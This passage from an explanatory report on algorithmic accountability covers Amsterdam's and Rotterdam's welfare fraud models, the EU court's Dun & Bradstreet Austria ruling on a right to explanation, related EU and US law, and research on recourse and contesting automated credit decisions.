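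The accounts also differ on whether the model worked. Lighthouse found that it mostly led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The city's research site reports that it seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. According to Lighthouse, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.

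Lighthouse suspects that the cut-off was too low, since the model had learned from records in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating. Raising the cut-off would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and nobody has established its cause.

The project team wanted another year to work on the model, but De Zwart advised the city to end the project. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended it because he couldn't exclude discrimination "with certainty". The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, objects that nobody can ever exclude bias with certainty. In her view, the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to reduce the worst kinds. Her criticism is fair, especially as the city already knew its caseworkers were biased.

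### What reading the model could and couldn't show

The model's readability did help in some ways. An additive model can show exactly which inputs raised a person's score, and staff used this during the pilot. Before passing on a flagged application, they went through a checklist, which included checking whether the model's three most important data points clearly suggested an unlawful claim. The journalists could also invent an applicant and trace how the model would score them.

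The council's objection to year of birth is a less clear case. Its members needed to know which inputs the model used and what they were for, and a city can publish that for an opaque model too. But a model with 15 inputs is easier to discuss than one with hundreds.

However, counting mistakes by group, rather than reading the curves, revealed the bias against migrants. The curves also couldn't have predicted what happened in the pilot. As an invented example, suppose the model flags everyone with four or more addresses on file. Among 1,000 Dutch applicants, 100 have that many addresses and nothing wrong with their application, compared with 130 among 1,000 foreign applicants. The model therefore wrongly flags foreigners 30% more often. If the next summer's applicants include 150 such people per 1,000 Dutch and still 130 per 1,000 foreigners, the disparity reverses, although the rule is the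 same. Forecasting that would require knowing who was going to apply.

Publishing a description of the model didn't help with this either. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's national Algorithm Register, lists the model as "out of use". But it still includes the claim, made before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

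It is also uncertain whether the flagged applicants benefited from the readable model. Dutch case law requires an authority to be able to explain to citizens why it singled them out for a check. The city could have taken the exact reasons from the model, but Çapkurt could not tell from the published documents whether it gave them to the flagged applicants.

### Rotterdam's unreadable model

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam scored welfare recipients for fraud risk using a large collection of decision trees that nobody could read. People did not know whether they were on the resulting list, or why, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). The city told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

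Lighthouse and the magazine WIRED did that work instead. *rotterdam risk score* describes how they used freedom-of-information law to get the code, the training data and the model. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) explain that the journalists then tested the model on anonymised data about residents to see how it would score people in particular circumstances. Foreign mothers who were struggling financially had some of the highest scores, and being young or speaking little Dutch raised the scores further. The journalists published these findings in 2023, about two years after Rotterdam stopped using the scores.

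Lighthouse got Amsterdam's model right away and could read it, but couldn't check whether it was fair because privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records. So the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse had to trust those totals, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Still, the tests revealed the disparity for parents, which the city hadn't looked for. The journalists could learn more about whom a model flags from an unreadable model with data than from a readable model without it.

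### Readability or openness

Amsterdam's first model shows that a readable model can be unfair even with well-meaning developers and outside reviewers, however one interprets the pilot. Everyone involved could read the model, but it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a plainer case. From 2012 to 2023, the national student-finance agency used a simple set of rules to help select students for checks on their grants, and the rules contributed to indirect discrimination.

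There is also a good case that the project worked as it should, because the city's openness let people judge the model and end it within months. Amsterdam measured its own failures and let outsiders check them, which is still unusual. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations exist of the systems governments use. But this openness did not require a readable model. The city could have counted wrong flags by group, published the results and run the journalists' tests with an opaque model too. The alderman's decision depended on those counts, so it was mostly due to the city's openness.

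Neither reading would satisfy critics who oppose risk profiling as such. De Zwart doubts that judging people's future behaviour from past data is legitimate. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on government risk-profiling algorithms (van Trigt 2026, *Amnesty International*).

After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, points out that this also meant choosing a biased process. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by the time the investigation appeared in 2025.

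## Dun & Bradstreet Austria: a legal right to an explanation

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her as too great a risk. She went to court to get an explanation. The case reached the European Union's highest court, which ruled on 27 February 2025 that people in her position have a right to one, and described what it must contain.

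### A refusal despite a good score

The facts come from the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which calls the customer CK. The score came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the score. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret meant it didn't have to tell her anything more.

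The company had told her that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting". Even if that was true, she couldn't tell from it whether her age or address, for instance, had lowered her score. The company had also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the law. The ruling was final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had already told CK enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the ruling. She sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value the formula gave to each item, and the ranges within which different data get the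 same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check what the company told her. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the law required.

CK could tell that something was wrong because the good score and the refusal contradicted each other, but she needed an explanation to find out what. Winning in 2019 hadn't been enough to get one. The Court of Justice of the European Union couldn't order one either. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that it only interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court.

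### What the explanation must contain

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract. In that case the person can still give her own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Under Article 15(1)(h) she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

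The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71 of the regulation's preamble, which isn't binding. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore gave no right to an explanation of a particular decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that year that the regulation's rights, taken together, required explanation in practice, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts.

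The Court of Justice agreed with Selbst and Powles. It reasoned that the information is mainly meant to let a person give her view and contest the decision, which she can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Article 15(1)(h) therefore includes a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of its result. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she can understand which data it used and how. The description must be concise, intelligible and easy to access.

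The Court held that sending CK the algorithm would not satisfy this, because neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A complicated calculation doesn't excuse a company from the duty to explain. The Court did not, however, rule that CK may never see the formula.

For a score like hers, the Court suggested that the Vienna judges could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a company adds up points and accepts anyone with at least 50. A customer gets 10 points if she is under 30 and 25 if she is aged 30 or over. She gets 10 if she has lived at the same address for less than two years and 15 if she has lived there longer. Her district earns her 20, the maximum. A 28-year-old who moved last year scores 40, so the company refuses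 her. It could tell her that she would have passed at 30, and that a longer stay at her address would have raised her score only to 45. She can't make herself older, so this is poor advice for recourse, but she learns that her age decided the matter and can object to that.

### How good a definition is it?

The Court insists on faithfulness and brevity, two of the five properties that an explanation of the refused loan needed. It also wants the explanation to be usable, mainly for contesting the decision. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) finds five purposes for explanations in EU law, including control over a model's performance, and an engineer checking performance would need a quite different explanation from the one CK needs. The Court only suggests a contrast with other possible data, and it does not require stability. So the company could truthfully tell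 the 28-year-old that she would have passed at 30 without mentioning that it revises the pass mark every year.

The words "actually applied" are probably the most important in the judgment. They mean that Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it reached the result that led to the refusal, rather than give a plausible account of credit scores in general. It also has to explain why that result differed from the one it sent to CK.

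The Vienna court asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation is true, and the Court of Justice didn't really answer. It pointed to her right to verify her personal data, but a company can have her date of birth right and still misreport how it used it. Anyone who can run the model can test a counterfactual, but CK can't run it, so she has to trust the company or persuade an authority to check.

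Brevity also conflicts with faithfulness here, as it did for the refused loan. A company that uses a large neural network can send a few true statements about the customer's case, and a court may accept them. Górski (2026) reports in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough, so this conflict may matter less in lending than it seems.

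Lawyers who have examined the technical methods are not very encouraging. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), published the month before the judgment, showed current methods to legal scholars and could not conclude that any complied with the GDPR. In 2024 Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya, Marco Huber and two colleagues compared the requirements of several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. They found that each area needs explanations with different properties, and that existing methods don't fully provide those properties, especially correctness.

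*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) notes that legal explanations in general needn't be fully personalised and may address a category such as the "average" customer. Such an explanation can't be enough for CK, whose right covers her own result.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence was secrecy. The Court ruled that a company which believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The expert's list of other people's scores would go through the same process. The Court also held that EU law doesn't allow Austria's rule, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

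This is an improvement on what happened to Eric Loomis. The Wisconsin justices accepted the secrecy of COMPAS partly because the sentencing judge hadn't seen the formula either. Under the European ruling, someone independent must see whatever the company wants to withhold, though CK herself may never see it. Górski reports that earlier European cases mostly let companies withhold source code and exact weights as long as they disclosed the main factors. The arrangement works only if the authority understands what it receives, and the Vienna court needed an expert just to work out what to ask for.

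### Which decisions the law covers

CK's right depended on an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, and her own case waited a year for that ruling. Article 22 covers a *decision*, but Dun & Bradstreet only produced a score, and the phone operator refused her. If the score wasn't a decision, Dun & Bradstreet could deny having made one, and the operator could say it knew nothing about the scoring. The Court closed most of this gap in December 2023. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that an automated score is itself a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when entering into or ending a contract.

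The new Consumer Credit Directive protects loan customers even if the lender can argue that its staff don't draw strongly on the score. Article 18(8) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) applies whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The customer can demand a clear explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. If the lender rejects her application, it has to tell her that it used automated processing and how to contest the result.

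These rules apply from 20 November 2026, but each country has to put them into its own law. Austria did so in time with a new consumer credit act, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) from the trade association Handelsverband. Spain missed the date, as *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) in Qué! reported the next day. An ordinary phone contract probably isn't credit under the directive, so someone like CK would still have to rely on the GDPR.

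Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, people can also demand an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision seriously affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes credit scoring, selecting job applicants and deciding eligibility for public benefits. The decision needn't be solely automated, so the right could help people in cases like Amsterdam's, where staff acted on a model's flags. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same one, and Górski concludes that it therefore doesn't cover credit scoring.

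It isn't clear when people can start using Article 86. In July 2026 the EU passed Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed parts of the Act. The general starting date remained 2 August 2026, but the requirements for systems listed in Annex III moved to 2 December 2027, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so under that text it already applies.

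However, Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A company can argue that no system on the list is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use the right before then. The opposite argument is that Article 86 refers to the list directly. The company's reading seems stronger, because Article 6 also exempts some systems on the list, and without it nobody can tell which ones are exempt.

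Many systems may not have to comply with the AI Act even after 2027. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that high-risk systems already in use by then remain outside the Act unless their design changes significantly. However, those meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

### What American lenders have to say

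American law has required reasons for refused credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an applicant must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach its qualifying score. The official commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

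For points systems, the commentary suggests that a lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and give as its reasons the factors on which she falls furthest short. Suppose people who only just pass the invented phone company's test average 22 points for age, 15 for district and 14 for time at their address. The 28-year-old is 12 points short on age and 4 short on time at her address, so a lender using this method would list those two.

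This is a feature attribution with a sensible reference group, people who narrowly succeeded. But she can't learn from the list that a longer stay at her address would still have left her at 45. Under the commentary, the lender can even write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short or too long. Every refused applicant gets the American notice automatically, whereas CK had to ask and then sue, but the notice contains much less than the Court of Justice requires.

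In 2022 the American regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, stated in Circular 2022-03 that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own models is no excuse. The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, less than three months after the European judgment rejected the same excuse. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give reasons, but the official warning about opaque models is no longer in effect.

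| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can get | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | solely automated, with serious effects | the procedure and principles applied to her data | since 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | credit assessments involving automated processing | an explanation and a review | from 20 November 2026, through national laws |
| AI Act, Article 86 | based on a high-risk system's output | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | formally since 2 August 2026, perhaps usable only from 2 December 2027 |
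| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | refused credit, whoever or whatever decided | the specific main reasons | since the 1970s |

### Why people might be owed an explanation

The Court of Justice based its ruling on the aims of a regulation, but the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a moral right to explanations whatever the law provides. Her argument starts from people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", roughly the ability to represent your interests and pursue your goals within an institution. This ability matters most when the institution has power over people who can't easily avoid it, as an employer, a lender or a government office often does.

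To advocate for themselves, people need to know an institution's rules in advance so that they can plan. After a decision, they need to know how the institution applied the rules so that they can spot mistakes and hold somebody responsible. Opacity prevents both. Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to explanations, because self-advocacy is an important interest, explanations are necessary to protect it, and the burden of giving them is tolerable. People need to know how the rules and the facts led to the result, and also what justifies the rules.

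Krishnan names the goal of an explanation and looks for other ways to reach it. An inspector could check scores on everyone's behalf and would probably find more errors than customers would. But that wouldn't help people plan, and the inspector would decide which errors were worth pursuing. Vredenburgh wants people to be able to act for themselves, and an explanation is much harder to replace for that purpose than for detecting discrimination. Whether people who get an explanation win their challenges is a separate question.

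Her argument also requires more than the Court's suggestion would provide. A customer who learns that she would have passed at age 30 knows how the rule worked in her case, but not why her age should matter to a phone company. But the interest is weaker when little is at stake. Being refused one €10 contract matters little if another operator will accept you, but it becomes serious if every operator buys the same score.

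### Human decision-makers are opaque too

In 2019 John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan objected that calls for explainable AI often apply a double standard, because people can't fully explain their decisions either. There is good evidence that people misreport their reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the rightmost pair, but none mentioned its position, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

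When a loan officer explains a refusal, we accept an explanation based on the officer's beliefs and aims, and don't ask what happened in the officer's brain. Zerilli and colleagues think a machine's decisions should be explained in roughly the same way, and that asking for its inner workings holds it to a higher standard than people.

This is a good objection to demanding the full calculation, but the Court of Justice doesn't demand that, and the objection doesn't show that customers need no explanation. If a human clerk had refused CK on a hunch, Article 15(1)(h) would have given her no comparable right to the clerk's reasons. That is also a double standard, but Vredenburgh's argument doesn't exempt the clerk, so the obvious remedy is to require reasons for both human and automated decisions, as American credit law does.

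Treating models somewhat differently from clerks also seems justified. With almost no effort, a company can rerun a model with one fact changed and see whether the result changes. It can't do that with a clerk, who will remember the first application. A company that uses a model has less excuse for not telling the customer what made the difference, because it can easily find out.

### Explanation or justification?

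Górski accepts that customers deserve reasons but thinks technical explanations are the wrong kind. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how somebody arrives at a conclusion and what justifies it. Like Müller, he thinks explaining what caused a decision is no substitute for justifying it. A judge who relies on an expert can't simply write that the expert decided, and in Górski's view a bank that relies on a score can't simply cite the score. It should set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that leads from them to the decision.

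Górski's evidence is that lay users struggle with the technical methods. When he and a colleague showed lawyers texts in which software had highlighted the words that mattered most, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret the highlighting. In another of his studies, tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike anything they normally worked with. Górski calls a right that yields only explanations like these a "regulatory fiction". He also credits Berlin's data protection authority with being the first to require a justification. In 2023 it fined a bank €300,000 after an algorithm refused a credit card to a customer with a high income and the bank gave him only general information about scoring.

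Górski is right that a list of weights isn't a reason. But a justification alone would be worse for someone like CK. A bank could write a well-argued letter about a customer's ability to pay when its model had refused her for being 28, and she would spend her appeal disputing reasons that played no part in the decision. Somebody has to find out what the model did before anyone can know what needs justifying. Górski's conclusion is milder than his title, since he wants the right to cover both technical explanation and legal justification.

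He also suggests that a language model could write the justifications, using the customer's file and the output of the technical methods. He recognises that the model might produce convincing falsehoods, and is working on adding rules written by experts. Without a check against the scoring model, the letters could become more persuasive but no more accurate, like the game commentary in Lipton's example.

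## After a refusal: changing the outcome or contesting it

The hypothetical applicant, who has an income of 40, debt of 10 and no steady job, can respond to the refusal by changing her circumstances (recourse) or by arguing that the bank got her case wrong (contestation). An explanation that helps with one may be useless for the other.

### The cheapest change that works

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, treat the model as fixed and look for the cheapest change a that solves

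minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is her data, f is the model, +1 means approval, and A(x) is the set of changes she can make. The counterfactual search by Wachter and colleagues had no such set, so it could return changes she can't make, such as becoming younger.

Suppose the applicant can't take a job because she is looking after a sick parent, but could get her income to 50 or 60 and her debt down to 5 or 0. Ustun and colleagues compare the options by how many percentiles each would move her among the bank's customers, counting only the input that moves furthest. If each step in income or debt is worth 20 percentiles, raising her income to 60 moves her 40 percentiles, and so does paying off the whole debt. Raising her income to 50 and cutting her debt to 5 also brings her score to 0 (5 − 1 − 4), but moves her only 20 percentiles on each input, so it is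 the smallest change by this measure.

She has only nine combinations to check. For models with more inputs, Ustun and colleagues use an integer-programming solver, which finds the best combination without trying them all. In their experiments, it took less than a tenth of a second per person to either find the easiest change or prove that no change would work. Ordinary counterfactual programs can't prove that, because they may have missed a change that works. The solver's proof applies only to linear models, and the loan rule is linear once we treat the job as fixed.

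In one experiment they used records of 30,000 credit-card customers and assumed that people could change only their spending, payments and education. They trained several models that differed in how strongly the training discouraged the use of many inputs. The models made about the same number of errors. Under the models with the most inputs, every refused customer had some recourse, and the median cost was 0.20. Under the models with the fewest, some customers had none, and the median cost for the rest was 0.39. The main obstacle was an input for whether someone had *ever* defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. A lender could replace it with an input for recent defaults. Models with fewer inputs are usually easier to read, so in this experiment the more readable models gave people less recourse.

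A bank can therefore guarantee recourse by checking its model, even if it never tells applicants why it refused them. In the simplest case, everyone has recourse if a linear model uses only inputs that everyone can change and doesn't refuse everyone. The change required may still be unrealistic, such as raising an income from $50,000 to $1 million. Applicants need to know what to change, but that isn't the same as knowing the main reason for the refusal.

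### How advice fails

Suppose the applicant spends a year paying off her debt, and meanwhile the bank raises its cut-off from 0 to 0.5. She scores 0, and the bank refuses her again. Raising her income to 60 or getting a steady job instead would also have given her a score of only 0. She now needs an income of 65, or an income of 45 combined with either a steady job or no debt.

Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that the bank would have to approve her even if its model had changed. That would solve this problem, but Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe several others. Counterfactual advice assumes that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do, that the lender can judge from its data which changes are easy, and that the change affects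 nothing else in the person's life. It also assumes that the model is stable, that increasing a favourable value always improves the person's chances, and that the decision can only be yes or no.

All of these can be false. Someone who follows advice to raise his income may move to a better-paid job, and the lender may then refuse him because his length of employment has reset to zero. Someone who stays in a job to qualify for a loan may give up better health insurance elsewhere. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five, so waiting too long would hurt an applicant's chances. The lender also chooses which interest rate to give advice about, so following the advice may lead to a loan with a high rate. To avoid such mistakes, the lender would have to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, which most people would rather not share.

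Side effects can make the advice fail. If the applicant finds a steady job that pays only 38, she scores −0.2. Side effects can also make the advice unnecessarily demanding. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) describe a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 is $25,000 short. According to an ordinary counterfactual, he needs to earn $25,000 more or save $5,000 more. But if people save 30% of their salary, as the example assumes, a raise also increases his savings, so a smaller raise would be enough.

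To predict the effect of a raise, Karimi and colleagues first calculate how much this applicant's savings exceed 30% of his salary, which is $2,500. They then set his salary to, say, $85,000 and recalculate his savings as 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000. His total is now $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. For 50 refused people in a set of German credit records, ordinary advice required 39% more effort on average than advice of this kind under one type of model, and 65% more under another. Those figures depend on the researchers' assumptions about which inputs affect which, and a real bank would have to make such assumptions too.

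### Becoming creditworthy or only looking it

Advice can also stop working because people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a company that screens applicants for programming jobs with a model that favours a master's degree or frequent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree teaches people to program, while GitHub activity is only a sign of skill, and people can fake it with software. If the company recommends more activity and many applicants fake it, activity will no longer predict skill. The next version of the model won't use it, and the company will reject people who followed its advice.

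The same could happen at the bank. Suppose 5 of 100 debt-free customers default. Another 100 people follow the bank's advice to pay off their debts, but they do it by borrowing from relatives, which doesn't appear in the bank's records. They owe as much as before, and 20 of them default. The bank now sees 25 defaults among 200 apparently debt-free customers, or 12.5%. If it accepts a default rate of at most 10%, its retrained model will refuse applicants who appear debt-free, including those who really are.

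König and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts students' first-year college grades. They simulated people following the advice, then retrained the model on data in which a third of the records came from those people. Acceptance of people who had followed ordinary counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80%. Advice that took account of side effects, as Karimi's method does, did just as badly if it included changing mere signs of ability. Acceptance didn't fall when the advice was to change only causes of good grades. The researchers had deliberately made the signs easier to change, so the 80% fall shows how badly advice can fail and isn't an estimate of the usual effect.

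They conclude that organisations should recommend only changes that make people better qualified. Such advice benefits both the bank and the applicant, but to give it the bank has to know what causes people to repay, and its model only predicts who will. Even sound advice can fail, for example when the people who take a degree on a company's advice are less able than earlier graduates, which makes a degree weaker evidence of ability.

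### Unequal recourse

Suppose the bank refuses 30% of applicants in each of two groups. Refused applicants in the first group typically score −0.5 and need 5,000 euros more income, while those in the second typically score −2 and need 20,000 more. The refusal rates are equal, but refused applicants in the second group typically need four times as much extra income to get a loan. Popoola and Sheppard attribute such gaps to differences in the groups' circumstances combined with the position of the model's decision boundary, not to intentional discrimination.

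Gaps in the training data can have the same effect. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on 112,500 people and another on the same records without the 14,380 people under 35. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) reports that women had worse recourse than men on every measure in all 4,142 solutions it compared.

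Making a model's decisions fairer doesn't necessarily make recourse fairer. In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) generated 3,357 counterfactuals from five datasets, most of them about credit. Reweighting the training records, much as Amsterdam did, made approvals more equal on several datasets. But the average gap between groups in how much people had to change rose from 0.0076 to 0.0121, on a scale from 0 to 1. These gaps are small, and the researchers counted a gap only if it went against the disadvantaged group, so chance alone would produce a positive average. Reweighting certainly didn't make recourse fairer, but the evidence that it does harm is modest.

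The method of generating advice made a clearer difference. When the program advised people to become like the most similar person the model had accepted, disadvantaged groups had to change more. A program that could also consider combinations of characteristics not found in the records almost removed the gap. So a bank might reduce the inequality without changing its model. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) trains a program to give advice that balances fairness between similar individuals with fairness between groups.

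Protecting people against changes in the model can make the inequality worse. The obvious way to protect them is to advise them to aim higher, such as for an income of 70 instead of 60. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) test such advice on 39 datasets and find that it pushes people towards profiles that are common among successful applicants, which usually means the majority's, and widens the gaps between groups. They suggest the lender should share the burden. When it updates its model, it can usually choose among several that are equally accurate, so it could pick one that approves the people who followed its earlier advice. This is easy for the lender, and it seems fairer than making every applicant prepare for a model that doesn't exist yet.

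### When is a decision wrong?

Recourse presupposes that the bank was right to refuse. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what an applicant would need in order to show that the bank was wrong.

A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches the fact the bank cares about, which is whether she would repay. It is *epistemically correct* if it matches what her true data justify. If τ is the lowest chance of repayment that the bank accepts, it should approve her when

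P(repays | her data) > τ

Suppose the approval threshold τ is 90%, and 95 of every 100 people with her data would repay. Approving all 100 is epistemically correct, but it is normatively incorrect for the five who default. The bank's actual decision can be wrong in either sense, because the bank has only an estimate of the repayment probability and whatever data are on file.

"Normatively correct" refers only to the bank's own aims, which may themselves be unjust. Freiesleben and colleagues set that question aside because they want grounds that the bank can't reject without abandoning its own principles. They distinguish four levels, from strongest to weakest:

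| Level | What is wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | the bank misjudged whether she would repay | overlooked facts that override the data |
| Epistemic contestability | the bank misjudged what her data justify | wrong data, or conflicting predictions from equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | the decision is wrong for her or someone similar | a counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with a correct intuition |
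| Somewhere inaccuracy | the estimated probability is wrong for her or someone similar | a LIME result that conflicts with a correct intuition |

They argue that standard explanations address only the last two. Only the first two give the bank a reason to reverse its decision. One of their examples is a decision tree trained on German credit records, which refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. The two applications are almost identical and should get the same answer, so one of the answers is wrong, but the mistake may be the approval rather than the refusal.

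For the same applicant, LIME gave the requested amount a positive weight, as if borrowing more made people more likely to repay. This suggests that the model's probability estimates are inaccurate, but the refusal could still be correct. If the bank requires a 90% chance of repayment, it will refuse her whether the model's estimate is 60% or 70%.

Anchors, a method from 2018, looks for a short rule under which the model almost always makes the same decision. It might show, for example, that the bank refuses nearly everyone who wants a long loan and has a weak current account. An applicant who is sure that large savings make up for both can infer that the bank misjudges some people. The proof that this isn't enough to reverse a refusal uses an applicant who doesn't have large savings herself. If she did, and was right about their importance, the refusal would be wrong in her case too. But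 she could argue that without the Anchors rule, so the explanation would add little.

### Evidence that justifies a reversal

Wrong data is the simplest ground for contesting a refusal. Suppose the bank confused the applicant with someone of the same name and recorded a debt of 10 when she has none. Her correct score is 4 − 0 − 4 = 0, so under the bank's own rule she should have received the loan, and the refusal should be overturned. If her real debt is 5, her correct score is −1, and she would still be refused after the mistake was fixed.

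She therefore has to know what is on file and what difference a correction would make. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to see their data and to have *what-if access*, which would let them run a limited number of alternatives through the model. Glenn Rodríguez, who found a wrong answer behind his COMPAS score, couldn't run such a test. The bank could reply that its model might also be wrong about people with her corrected data, but that would be admitting it shouldn't rely on the model.

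Conflicting predictions are a more surprising ground for contesting a refusal. Suppose the bank trains 100 equally accurate models with the same procedure, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting weights, and 60 refuse her while 40 approve her. If she should get the loan, 60 of the models are wrong, and if she shouldn't, 40 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her.

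That is a good reason for somebody to review her case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision, since most of the models still refuse her and the calculation doesn't show which side is right. There are always people near the cut-off, and a bank that had to approve all of them would in effect have lowered it. The formula can also understate a strong case. If 99 of 100 models approve her and the bank happens to use the one that doesn't, the formula guarantees only a 1% chance that a randomly picked model is wrong about her, yet the bank would find it very hard to defend the refusal. She would do better to ask how many of the other models approve her. She also has to trust the bank to train those models honestly, without looking at her case first.

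The last ground is a fact the model never considered. A student accused of cheating can show earlier drafts of the essay, and the loan applicant might have a brother who will guarantee the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if predictions are as good as the available information allows, using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But the proof assumes the bank gets this information about everyone. Applicants will mention a guarantor but not a likely job loss, so a bank that believed everything it heard would approve too many loans. Somebody therefore has to ask questions and weigh the answers. The researchers expect a negotiation, because the bank usually has no model that includes the new fact.

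### Knowing what to check

Nobody has to follow the model's calculation to produce this evidence. The applicant can check three inputs herself. But a real file may contain hundreds of entries, some from public records she has never seen, and an explanation could help her decide where to start. If the bank tells her it would have approved her with no debt, she will look at the debt first and find the mistake.

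The same sentence could also mislead her. Suppose the debt is real, but she has a steady job that the bank failed to record. The bank would still have approved her with no debt, so she may spend a year paying it off without learning of the mistake. A copy of all her data would protect her better than that explanation, and what-if access would show her which mistakes matter. What-if access provides counterfactual explanations that the applicant chooses instead of the bank, so the researchers' case is more against the explanations that organisations usually offer than against explanations in general.

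An explanation is harder to replace when she objects to the rule itself. This bank counts debt only against people without steady jobs, and she may think that unfair to people who look after relatives. Even if her data were accurate and a hundred models all agreed, she might still not know that the rule exists. Advice about what to change may not reveal it either. Barocas and colleagues warn that such advice can make a person believe the result was under her control when it depended mostly on something like race.

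## Medical models with known faults: what finds them

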